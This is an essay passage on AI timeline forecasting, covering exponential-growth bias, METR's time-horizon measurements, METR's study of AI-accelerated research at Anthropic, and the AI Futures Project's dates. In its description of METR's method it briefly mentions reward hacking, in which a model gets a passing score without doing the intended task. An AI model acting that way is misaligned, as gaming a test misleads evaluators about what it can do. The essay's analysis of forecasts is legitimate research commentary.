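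It can also be reasonable to expect to grow more worried. In an example Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace, who runs the surveys of AI researchers, a boat is heading down a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill. The passenger's risk of death is 8% now, and there is an 80% chance that it will rise to 10% when no sign appears. Similarly, someone who thinks AGI is likely but probably safe can expect to worry somewhat more as it gets closer, but raising their estimate of the risk to 50% would take something they had not foreseen.

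Carlsmith warns against applying the mathematics too strictly to very small probabilities. A person asked how likely it is that the next president will be a potato might say one in 10^50 and a moment later one in 10^40. Mathematically this is a very large change of mind, but the first number was never a considered belief. He also thinks that someone whose old estimate was bad should say "oops" and move directly to a better one, even if a coherent reasoner would never have moved so far.

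### Experiments on exponential growth

Carlsmith's evidence is mostly introspection. Psychologists have experimental evidence of a narrower problem called exponential growth bias, the tendency to see exponential growth as closer to a straight line than it is. Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published the classic study in 1975. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90% of its participants estimated less than half the correct answer, and two-thirds estimated less than a tenth of it.

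Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, found that a simple formula described the answers well. If a series grows by a factor of e^b at each step, people continue it as if the factor were αe^(βb), where α is about 1 or slightly more and β is typically below 0.2. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, a person who sees a quantity double at every step continues it as if it grew by 15%. After five steps the quantity is 32 times as large, but the person expects it to have only doubled. Showing people more of the series did not help, but Timmers and Wagenaar found in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* that presenting a decreasing series did.

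This early literature calls for some caution. In *On getting it right by being wrong*, Hamann (2022) calls one seminal, still widely cited study of how people extrapolate exponential growth "seriously flawed". However, newer experiments from the COVID-19 pandemic had similar results.

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies of Americans in March 2020. In the first, participants estimated the number of cases on each of the previous five days. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they underestimated the growth, by 45.7% on average. Conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did, so the error probably wasn't purely arithmetical. In the second study, a three-sentence warning about the mistake partly corrected it.

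Everyone in the third study learned the current number of cases and that it was doubling every three days. One group guessed the number 15 days ahead directly, and the other estimated it in five three-day steps. The second group's final estimates were 173% higher. Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, repeated this research with German students that November, when the pandemic was no longer new. They found a similarly strong bias, which a simple lesson reduced.

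The way growth is presented greatly affects how much people underestimate it. In *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021), some participants were told that a disease was growing by 26% a day and others that it was doubling every three days, which is nearly the same rate. The correct answer in both groups was just under a million cases, but the median guess was 15,000 in the first group and 256,000 in the second. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (Hutzler and colleagues, 2021), participants underestimated most when graphs used ordinary linear scales and came much closer when they used logarithmic ones, where equal distances represent equal multiples.

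Knowing about the bias is not enough to avoid it. In an earlier experiment, reported in Schonger and Sele's *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (2020), more than 80% of those asked to estimate case numbers thought other people would guess too low, but participants still guessed too low themselves. Econlib (2009) describes a study of economic growth in which around 90% of participants underestimated how much growth of 5% a year adds up to over 25 years, which is about 239%. Experts underestimated it less, so expertise seems to help somewhat.

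This could distort how people view AI. Between March 2025 and November 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured rose by an average of about 1.3 hours a month, to as much as 27 hours. If it kept rising by that amount each month, it would take another nine years to reach 167 hours, roughly a month of full-time work. At METR's estimated doubling rate, it would take less than ten months. Someone who assumes linear growth will find short timelines absurd without having examined the case for them.

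But the experimenters chose the growth rate or took it from records, whereas the main dispute about AI is whether the growth will last. Expecting it to slow may not be a mistake. Most exponential trends in real life eventually level off, and some psychologists think people underestimate such growth partly because they have learned this from experience. Sceptics who calculate with doubling times, as METR's reports encourage, are also much less prone to underestimating growth than people who guess by eye.

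None of these experiments was about AI. The closest thing to a direct test is the forecasting record. Todd finds that almost everyone underestimated recent AI progress, which is what we would expect if people systematically discount futures unlike the present. But we would also expect it if forecasters had reasoned well and progress had been surprising. To distinguish these explanations, an experiment would have to vary how strange a future seems while holding the evidence for it fixed.

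### Rare events that have not happened yet

Other experiments examine learning from experience. In a 2004 study by Ralph Hertwig and colleagues, some participants read the odds of two gambles, while others learned about them by drawing sample outcomes for as long as they liked. Those who read the odds chose as if rare outcomes were more likely than they really were, while those who sampled chose as if they were less likely.

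Small samples explain much of this. If an outcome has a 10% chance on each draw, someone who draws ten times has a 35% chance of never seeing it (0.9^10). Nobody alive has seen a technology overtake human experts at nearly everything, so someone who relies on experience alone has little reason to give the possibility any weight.

The comparison is loose, because the gambles had known odds and nobody can sample the arrival of AGI. It also suggests that some people could make the opposite error. Those who spend their time reading detailed scenarios such as *AI 2027* are more like the participants who read a description, and they may give a vivid possibility too much weight.

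### Smoke under the door

Social pressure could also keep people from taking a strange future seriously. In 1968 Bibb Latané and John Darley published an experiment in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Grace (2021) quotes Yudkowsky's summary of the results. A student alone responded 75% of the time. When three students sat together, five of the eight groups did not report the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. A student sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time.

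Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look panicky, so everyone tries to appear calm while checking the others, who also appear calm. On this view, a fire alarm is useful mainly because it makes leaving socially acceptable. In 2017 he argued that AGI will have no such alarm, because people will always be able to dispute the signs that appear, so there will be no moment when everyone knows that everyone else thinks AGI is near.

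Yudkowsky added that even the people closest to a breakthrough often fail to see it coming. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. To an expert who doesn't yet know how to do something, it may feel much the same whether it is two years away or fifty. AI researchers also judge how far away AGI is by how hard their work is with present tools, and that work will always be hard, because companies pay them to do what is barely possible. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of prominent researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing that AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers.

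This is a good argument against confident long timelines, but it doesn't support short ones. If people would feel that AGI is far away whether or not it was, we can infer little from that feeling about when AGI will arrive. Yudkowsky accepted this, and thought people could rarely predict such breakthroughs confidently more than a year or two ahead.

Grace agrees that embarrassment makes people less cautious, but doubts that alarms solve the problem even for fires. In a filmed rerun of the experiment, the participant surrounded by actors stayed in the room while a fire alarm rang. All ten people who died in a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store were in the restaurant, where some customers had reportedly wanted to finish their meals. Grace thinks alarms mostly work by waking people up, making an unbearable noise, or signaling that someone in authority wants the building empty.

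Grace also points out that people have often acted on risks without a single decisive event. Concern about the ozone layer and about early genetic engineering began with a few people and grew as they found evidence and persuaded others. Grace expects concern about AI to spread the same way, more slowly than it should but without total paralysis.

Events since then fit Grace's account better, since many people changed their minds without any alarm. The surveyed researchers' timelines shortened by more than a decade between 2022 and 2023, and in 2026 many AI company employees signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement. Yudkowsky can fairly reply that there is still nothing like general agreement.

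The smoke experiment shows that calm companions can suppress a response to a warning sign. It can't show that any particular sign is real, and there was no fire in the room. Grace makes the same point about the fear of looking foolish, which holds back both true and false alarms. Grace's list of things that people may be relaxed about partly through fear of ridicule includes soil loss and nanotechnology, but also spiders and the conspiracy theory that Democratic elites drink children's blood.

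### The habit of expecting the end

Believers have their own biases. *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a mid-2025 post by a longtime member of the online community that did much to popularize AI risk, asks readers to reconsider their focus on doom if life in January 2028 still feels basically the same. The writer's parents had lived through predictions of unbreathable air by the 1970s, civilization-ending population collapse, the Y2K computer bug and the end of the Mayan calendar in 2012, and they greeted each new one with "This again."

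The post compares talk about AI to a Shepard tone, a repeating sound that seems to rise in pitch forever. It suggests that some people carry an old fear, perhaps of death or from early childhood, and attach it to whatever plausible danger is available. When such people gather, they assure one another that the danger is as terrible as it feels, and the fear grows. The writer says this is a guess that would be hard to disprove, and that the danger from AI may also be real.

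Social pressure may also lead people to expect AGI soon, and this explanation doesn't require a theory of trauma. Someone whose friends all expect AGI soon may find it as embarrassing to doubt this as a student in Latané and Darley's experiment found it to leave the smoky room. The experiment gives no reason to think that social pressure always favours calm.

The first commenter on the post objects to the date, saying that most people they know with reasonably short timelines thought 2032–2037 the most likely period, so an ordinary 2028 would not surprise them. This was a good objection in 2025, but it applies less well to the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, which will look worse if January 2028 comes without a superhuman AI researcher.

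How life feels in 2028 is a worse test, for the same reasons that a normal-seeming present is weak evidence today. The post says that "basically like it does today" is hard to define. It also says that a widely read forecast could fail because people acted on it, which would give believers an excuse whatever happened. The post therefore asks them to say in advance what they would expect to see if people's actions had made the forecast fail, and what they would expect if their own fears had distorted it.

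### Explaining a belief and refuting it

A belief can have a bad cause and still be true. Treating the cause as a refutation is the genetic fallacy, and both sides of this dispute commit it. If a sceptic's 1% estimate rests entirely on how odd AGI sounds, other people should give that estimate no weight, but learning this doesn't raise the probability to 50%. Likewise, a forecaster's dread may have begun in childhood, but that doesn't make METR's measurements any less accurate.

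The cause of a belief matters when the belief is the only evidence offered. If someone says only that AGI by 2031 feels absurd, or feels close, a listener has to ask whether that person would feel the same way if they were wrong. A forecaster who publishes the data and assumptions behind a date can also be wrong, but readers can look for the mistake without knowing anything about the forecaster's psychology.

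## How do researchers arrive at short timelines?

The argument for a short timeline usually starts with a measured trend in what AI can do. Researchers then ask what is driving the trend, and whether AI's growing help with AI research will speed it up. Erdil accepts the trend but doubts that this feedback will speed it up much, and arrives at a date more than a decade later than Kokotajlo's.

### How METR measures a time horizon

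The best-known trend is the growth of METR's time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method used for the original measurements. METR starts with over a hundred self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A computer can score the result of each task.

METR then pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the task's length is two hours (the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4). Where METR lacks reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or the time the task took during quality checks.

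Next, an AI model attempts every task six times. Reviewers look at suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which a model gets a passing score without doing what the task intended. METR then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time the task takes people. In its simplest form the curve is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which p is 0.8, and it is always shorter than h. With β at 1, a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours would have an 80% horizon of two hours.

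A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. Their chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

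METR measures a task by how long it would take a capable newcomer, such as a freelancer, rather than someone who already knows the project. It thinks these times probably overstate how long the work would take an expert who does it every day. METR also does not count a thousand one-hour math problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them separately. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

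### Extending the line

METR compared several curves for models released between 2019 and March 2025. An exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a fixed date. METR doesn't fit an S-curve because it has seen no slowing, and until growth slows, small changes in the data would give very different estimates of where the curve levels off.

When METR (2026) revised the tasks in January 2026, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and the new figures mostly fell within the earlier margins of error. By May even the revised tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best models, and METR considered estimates above 16 hours unreliable. Kinniment and colleagues therefore used harder tasks for the November update, in which they estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours.

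Extrapolating means counting the doublings between 27 hours and a target, then multiplying by the doubling time. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 6.2 times 27 hours, or 2.6 doublings. The table also uses the older doubling time of seven months, in case the recent pace doesn't last.

| Target horizon | Doublings from 27 hours | If doubling takes 3.6 months | If doubling takes 7 months |
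|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (a working month) | 2.6 | About 9 months, in the second half of 2027 | About 18 months, in mid-2028 |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 6.2 | About 22 months, in autumn 2028 | About 43 months, in mid-2030 |
| 20,000 hours (ten working years) | 9.5 | About 34 months, in autumn 2029 | About 67 months, in mid-2032 |

All but one of these dates fall before the end of 2031. Making the target task ten times longer adds only 3.3 doublings, which take a year at the fast pace and just under two years at the slow one. So people who extrapolate time horizons can disagree widely about how long a task AI must be able to do and still predict dates within a few years of each other.

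The calculation assumes that the doubling time stays the same, that 27 hours is about right, and that succeeding half the time is enough. It also depends on having a reason to think that a month or a year is the task length that matters. A research project may take a year, but nobody has shown that AI with a one-year horizon could run a laboratory.

The largest assumption is that progress on these tasks carries over to other work. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with horizons of different lengths, and expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. If AI's horizon in some field were a hundredth of its horizon in software and grew at the same rate, it would take 6.6 doublings to reach software's current level, or about two years at the fast pace and nearly four at the slow one. METR's tasks are also tidier than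 most jobs, and AI does worse when tasks are messy or when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test.

Forecasters also use their judgment to adjust the trend line. In January 2026, the long-run trend implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Cotra guessed 24 hours because growth might have sped up, and gave a 60% chance that the figure would be between about 15 and 40 hours. Her range was this wide even though she knew the data well and was forecasting less than a year ahead.

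### What is behind the trend

A trend is more likely to continue if its causes are likely to continue. Researchers usually combine the causes into one quantity, effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a company trains a model with three times the computing power, using algorithms that need only a third as much computing for the same result, effective compute grows ninefold.

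Reinforcement learning has been a large part of the recent progress. Epoch AI found that progress on three measures of ability accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It found no acceleration on a fourth measure, WeirdML V2, which tests models without external tools. That may be because companies have not focused their reinforcement learning on that kind of setup, but with only about a year of earlier data, Epoch AI may also have missed a change.

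If all the acceleration came from practice on problems with checkable answers, it might be weak evidence of progress in other abilities. Evidence from pretraining is useful here because companies pretrain a model before reinforcement learning begins. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a vast amount of text. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Its perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, would be 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower loss and perplexity mean better predictions.

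OpenAI published the loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Nine months at the new rate lower the loss by about 0.12, more than the drop of about 0.09 over four years at the old rate.

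Under standard scaling laws, progress should have slowed. Each tenfold increase in computing power removes a fixed proportion of the loss that remains above some minimum, so each increase reduces the loss by less than the one before. Something other than a steady increase in computing power must therefore have changed at OpenAI.

Better algorithms are an obvious explanation for the recent acceleration. Tenobrus, a METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), thinks that companies' more efficient use of computing power accounts for a very large part of it. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) takes a more mundane possibility as the default explanation, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of saved-up research at once.

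Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), and it also falls over time. He considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. The loss data weaken one argument for expecting a slowdown, that pretraining has stopped yielding much and companies are using up the gains from reinforcement learning. But they do not give a date, because loss leaves out everything the model learns from reinforcement learning and nobody has a formula for converting a fall of 0.1 into months of progress towards top human experts.

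### How METR studied Anthropic

The argument so far takes the rate of progress as given, but better AI may raise that rate because AI companies now use their own models to do AI research. Outsiders cannot easily tell by how much, and until late 2026 nearly all the evidence came from the companies themselves.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR studied Anthropic's rate of progress. METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the project from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data.

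The staff saw scores for models that Anthropic had not released. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that they dated each model from when most employees could use it, because a model can help build its successor long before the public hears of it. They did not ask to try the models themselves.

Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They found that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

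The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it covers errors in each model's score, but not the choice of models or statistical assumptions. Under other reasonable assumptions, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers gives an estimate of 1.4. This could mean that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, which would make the later rise look too steep, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

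METR also considered evidence besides the index. Its overall estimate for well-specified tasks is roughly twice the old rate, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible, though the team was not unanimous.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Faster progress shows that AI is speeding up research only if other explanations fail. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI was responsible for most of the extra speed, "perhaps" about 80%. It called this a guess with substantial uncertainty.

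Some of the reasons for expecting short timelines are public. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. In informal Slack polls, the average answer was that Anthropic's best internal model let staff work about 12 times as fast. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Anthropic's staff also disagreed about how much of the acceleration was due to AI, and another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

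Most of the best evidence is secret. Anthropic could redact any non-public information and, according to METR, said its redactions removed details that could help other developers go faster. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can therefore see how the 1.9 figure changes under different assumptions, but they largely have to trust the 80% figure.

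There is good reason to place some trust in METR. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that it is a nonprofit funded by donations, and it kept control of its conclusions. It also disclosed awkward facts. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Anthropic had also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

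Anthropic's private estimate was close to METR's. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the unpublished version of the same report gave a central estimate just under two, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, though it thought the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models of mid-July may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The two estimates use the same data, so they are not independent, but their agreement shows that METR was not reading a dramatic result into figures Anthropic thought unremarkable.

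METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, where researchers described only "signs of life". In October 2026, then, AI was mostly making human researchers much faster, and it was still some way from the point where a company would prefer to do without them.

### Why a doubling of progress needs far more than a doubling of productivity

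AI would have to make each researcher much more than twice as productive to double the rate of progress, because researchers' work is only one of the things that produce progress. Cotra (2026) works through the reasons in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

Effective compute grows partly because companies use more computing power and partly because their algorithms improve. AI research speeds up only the algorithms. If each part used to contribute one unit of growth a year, the total was two. Doubling it to four while computing power still contributes one requires algorithms to contribute three, so they must improve three times as fast. If computing power had contributed only half as much as algorithms, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

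Improving algorithms also takes more than researchers. They have to test their ideas, which uses computing power that AI assistance doesn't increase. Cotra assumes that research output depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments, in the form:

research output = labour^0.5 × experimental compute^0.5

If experimental compute stays on its previous trend, tripling output requires nine times as much labour. A range of 2 to 3 times for algorithms therefore becomes 4 to 9 times for labour.

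Finally, ideas get harder to find. A company that makes two years of progress in one also uses up two years' worth of the easier discoveries, so it needs even more research effort to keep up that pace. Cotra roughly guesses that the gain in labour after several months of this would be tenfold, and compares it to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. A team of ten would be worth less, because its members would have to coordinate and could not think ten times as fast.

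Cotra notes that tenfold is surprisingly close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. The match is mildly encouraging, but both numbers are rough. The staff voted with emoji, and Cotra's answer depends heavily on an assumption about experiments. If labour mattered twice as much as computing power, for instance, tripling research output would require only about a fivefold gain in labour (3^1.5).

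The AI Futures Project uses a slightly lower figure for overall progress, 1.7. Lifland and colleagues get it by counting only the part of METR's twofold acceleration that is due to AI. Raising 2 to the power of 0.8 gives about the same result. Under Cotra's assumptions, a 1.7-fold acceleration means algorithms improve 2 to 2.4 times as fast as before. For that, labour would have to increase roughly four to six times, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

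### What happens if the speed-up feeds on itself

The shortest timelines depend on this acceleration continuing to grow. As a toy example, suppose a company has just made two years' worth of progress at its old pace in one year, and that its pace doubles each time it makes that much progress. The next two years' worth will take six months, the two after that will take three months, and so on. The total is 6 + 3 + 1.5 + ... months, which never exceeds 12. This sort of reasoning leads Cotra to say that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year.

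If every two old years of progress add the same amount to the pace instead of doubling it, so that it goes from 2 to 3, 4 and 5 times the old rate, the steps take 8, 6 and 4.8 months. Progress still speeds up, but the total time no longer has a fixed limit, and ten old years of progress take a little over two years instead of less than one. The October 2026 figures alone don't show which pattern AI research will follow.

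In *Updates from METR report*, the researcher Tom Davidson (2026) argues that the METR study is strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion will follow. Davidson divides the feedback loop into stages. More capable AI supplies more research labour, the extra labour increases the total research effort, and the extra effort produces more capable AI.

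Davidson thinks the evidence is clear on the first of these, since a moderate rise in the ECI recently brought a large increase in useful labour. Davidson's view changed only a little on whether labour can raise total effort without more computing power. A near doubling of progress rules out the strictest claims that experiments are a bottleneck, but the bottleneck could still appear later, and some algorithms may be discoverable only with larger training runs. Recent gains from reinforcement learning suggest that extra effort produced better AI somewhat more easily than expected.

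According to Mowshowitz, METR concluded that it had observed no bottlenecks or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, says this conclusion covers the next year. Much of the supporting detail is redacted, so an outsider can't tell whether METR found positive reasons to expect smooth progress or simply found no obstacle in eleven weeks.

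### How the AI Futures Project gets its dates

Lifland and colleagues use several methods to forecast when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive. Most of these methods extend a recent trend until it reaches the level the forecasters think such a system needs.

One extrapolation concerns research taste, roughly the ability to choose promising experiments and learn the right things from them. If progress continues at its recent pace, without any further speed-up from automation, AI's research taste reaches the required level in July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its parameters. The project considers this notable because the method gives 2027 even without that speed-up.

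Another extrapolation starts from staff estimates of how much AI increases their productivity. Extending these exponentially gives a date of mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues think exponential growth may be too cautious an assumption, since it leaves out further automation, but also that the staff estimates may be too optimistic.

Anthropic has also published a graph of the share of its research tasks at different levels of automation. Continuing those trends gives a date of late 2027. A related method is based on how much each extra point on the ECI adds to AI's usefulness in software research. This amount has been growing, and if the growth continues linearly, the date is December 2027. If there was no meaningful automation a year earlier, the date moves to July 2027, because the whole increase must then have happened in twelve months.

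The project also cites a toy model by Davidson, in which superintelligence arrives in about a year if better software alone can sustain a runaway loop. That would put the superhuman AI researcher sometime in 2027. Much of the debate is about whether better software alone can sustain such a loop.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher | Includes further speed-up from automation? |
|---|---|---|
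| Research taste continues at its recent pace | July or September 2027 | No |
| Self-reported productivity grows exponentially | Mid-2028 | No |
| Anthropic's levels of automation keep rising | Late 2027 | No |
| Usefulness per ECI point keeps growing | July or December 2027 | Only through the trend |
| Davidson's toy model | Sometime in 2027 | Yes, by assumption |
| AI Futures model, filtered for a 1.7-fold acceleration | Median of February 2027 | Yes |

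The last method uses the project's full model, which simulates how AI research speeds up as AI improves. The researchers are unsure of many of the model's parameters, so they run it many times with different values, and each run gives a possible history. They keep only the histories that match the evidence, which are those in which AI is speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. In these histories, the median arrival date of the superhuman AI researcher is February 2027.

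This is earlier than the simple extrapolation of research taste because the surviving histories include further automation and the AI in them already has better taste. In the typical surviving history, AI matched a median human researcher's taste by September 2026. The dates get later if the histories must also match an acceleration of only 1.2 times in May 2026. Without this condition, the filter tends to keep histories in which the acceleration was growing even faster.

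Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November 2026, so fewer than 40 of 1,000 simulated histories would have passed the filter. The filter assumes that the real world is one of those unusual cases, but a result this surprising may also mean that the model is wrong.

Suppose the authors had thought there was a 10% chance that the model was badly wrong, and that an acceleration this large had a 30% chance of occurring if the model was badly wrong and a 4% chance if it was sound. Out of 1,000 cases, 30 would have a badly wrong model and the acceleration (1,000 × 0.1 × 0.3), and 36 would have a sound model and the acceleration (1,000 × 0.9 × 0.04). Seeing the acceleration would therefore raise the chance that the model is badly wrong from 10% to about 45% (30 out of 66).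 These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why the February 2027 date deserves less weight than its precision suggests.

Lifland and colleagues don't rely on the model alone. They looked for reasons why it had failed, reached no firm conclusion, and settled on an overall forecast of some time in 2027. They warned that they had published quickly and might have made mistakes, but thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

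### How much the methods share

Six methods all give dates between February 2027 and mid-2028. Their agreement would be stronger confirmation if they used separate evidence, but most of them depend on what has happened inside Anthropic. The filtered model uses METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, and the research-taste extrapolation uses the same recent pace. The automation trend comes from Anthropic's own graph, and the productivity estimates rest on self-reports. Lifland and colleagues say the METR study was the biggest single influence on their new forecasts.

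An error in that one source would move several dates together. If we replaced its figure of 2 with METR's all-developer figure of 1.4, and still attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI, AI would be speeding up progress by about 1.3 times. Cotra's method would then imply a two- to threefold gain in labour, rather than a four- to sixfold one. The source could also be right about the acceleration but wrong about its cause. In late 2026, nostalgebraist suggested in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic was only getting the boost from reasoning models that OpenAI had got in 2024.

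The forecasters are not fully independent either. Cotra works at METR, though not on the Anthropic study, and she thanks Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments on her essay about that study. Davidson's model is among the AI Futures Project's methods. When they all shorten their timelines within about a week of the same report, those changes should count as roughly one piece of news.

The time horizons and the loss data provide some support that does not depend on Anthropic's redacted evidence. METR measured the horizons on public models from several companies, and the loss figures come from OpenAI. However, the horizons share the ECI's bias towards tasks that a computer can grade, and Naam finds far shorter horizons in real work at OpenAI and Google.

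Without the Anthropic study, the case for 2027 becomes much weaker. The broader case for a short timeline, with even odds by about 2031, weakens less. In August, before METR had finished its work, Kokotajlo already gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and the time-horizon trend reaches year-long tasks by mid-2030 even at the older, slower pace. The broader case depends most on success on well-defined software tasks carrying over to the rest of what experts do.

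## Where could the case for short timelines fail?

### Does skill at AI research bring every other skill?

An AI that is better than anyone at AI research need not be better than the best lawyers, diplomats or managers at their jobs. The AI Futures Project expects the second ability to follow soon after the first. People with long timelines often doubt this, because they think progress in other fields depends on things that clever researchers can't hurry, such as collecting data on how people do those jobs. METR's study of Anthropic gives them no reason to change their minds. It measured how fast AI research was moving and, as Tadepalli (2026) points out in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, contains no evidence about whether expertise in other fields would soon follow.

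A short timeline needs both steps. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2029. To reach even odds of top-expert AI by 2031, they must also give at least a 62.5% chance (0.5 / 0.8) that the second step would follow in time. METR's findings are relevant only to the probability of the first step.

Patel argues that the second step will follow because learning methods carry over from one field to another. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve machine translation, but it also worked well for predicting text and generating images. They first debugged reasoning models on high-school mathematics and simple programming, and those models are now useful in many fields. Patel expects AI that is good at machine-learning research to make as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

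Patel and a student at Princeton compared the public training data and the model designs of 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The data improved mainly because machine-learning researchers got better at filtering text and producing synthetic text, which required no expertise in medicine or law, so the finding supports the sceptics less than it might seem to.

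This is a good reply for anything that people have written about at length. It is weaker for skills that leave few public records, such as running a negotiation, because filtering can't find text that nobody wrote. Patel concedes that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, but says it still can't do his video editor's job, even after all the general improvements since GPT-3. Kokotajlo answers, in his conversation with Erdil, that present models need far too much data to learn anything, but that this weakness will largely disappear once AI research speeds up. If he is right, an AI could learn a job from a few weeks of experience, as a new employee does, and the missing records would hardly matter. Otherwise, people will have to gather examples field by field, at the speed of ordinary work.

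### More AI labour or more computing power?

Tadepalli also doubts that AI labour explains most of the acceleration at Anthropic. METR dismissed faster growth in training compute as the cause, but did not rule out faster growth in the computing power that researchers use for experiments. When Cotra estimated how much AI must be helping, she assumed that this experimental computing power had stayed on its old trend. Tadepalli thinks it almost certainly hasn't, because a company would be foolish not to give its researchers more chips when they suddenly have more ideas to test.

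Tadepalli cites a model by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which doubling experimental computing power relative to trend speeds up overall progress by a factor of 1.24, with no change in how much AI helps. Cotra's simpler formula gives almost the same answer. Doubling the computing power multiplies research output by √2, or about 1.41. If better algorithms normally supply half of all progress, overall progress speeds up by a factor of (1 + 1.41) / 2, or about 1.2. Extra computing power also reduces how much AI labour one has to assume. Tripling research output takes nine times the labour if experimental computing power is on trend, but only 4.5 times if it is double the trend.

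This matters for forecasts because the two causes grow in different ways. AI labour grows as AI improves, so it could speed up its own growth. Computing power for experiments grows only as fast as a company can buy chips or move them from other uses, and it can move only a limited number.

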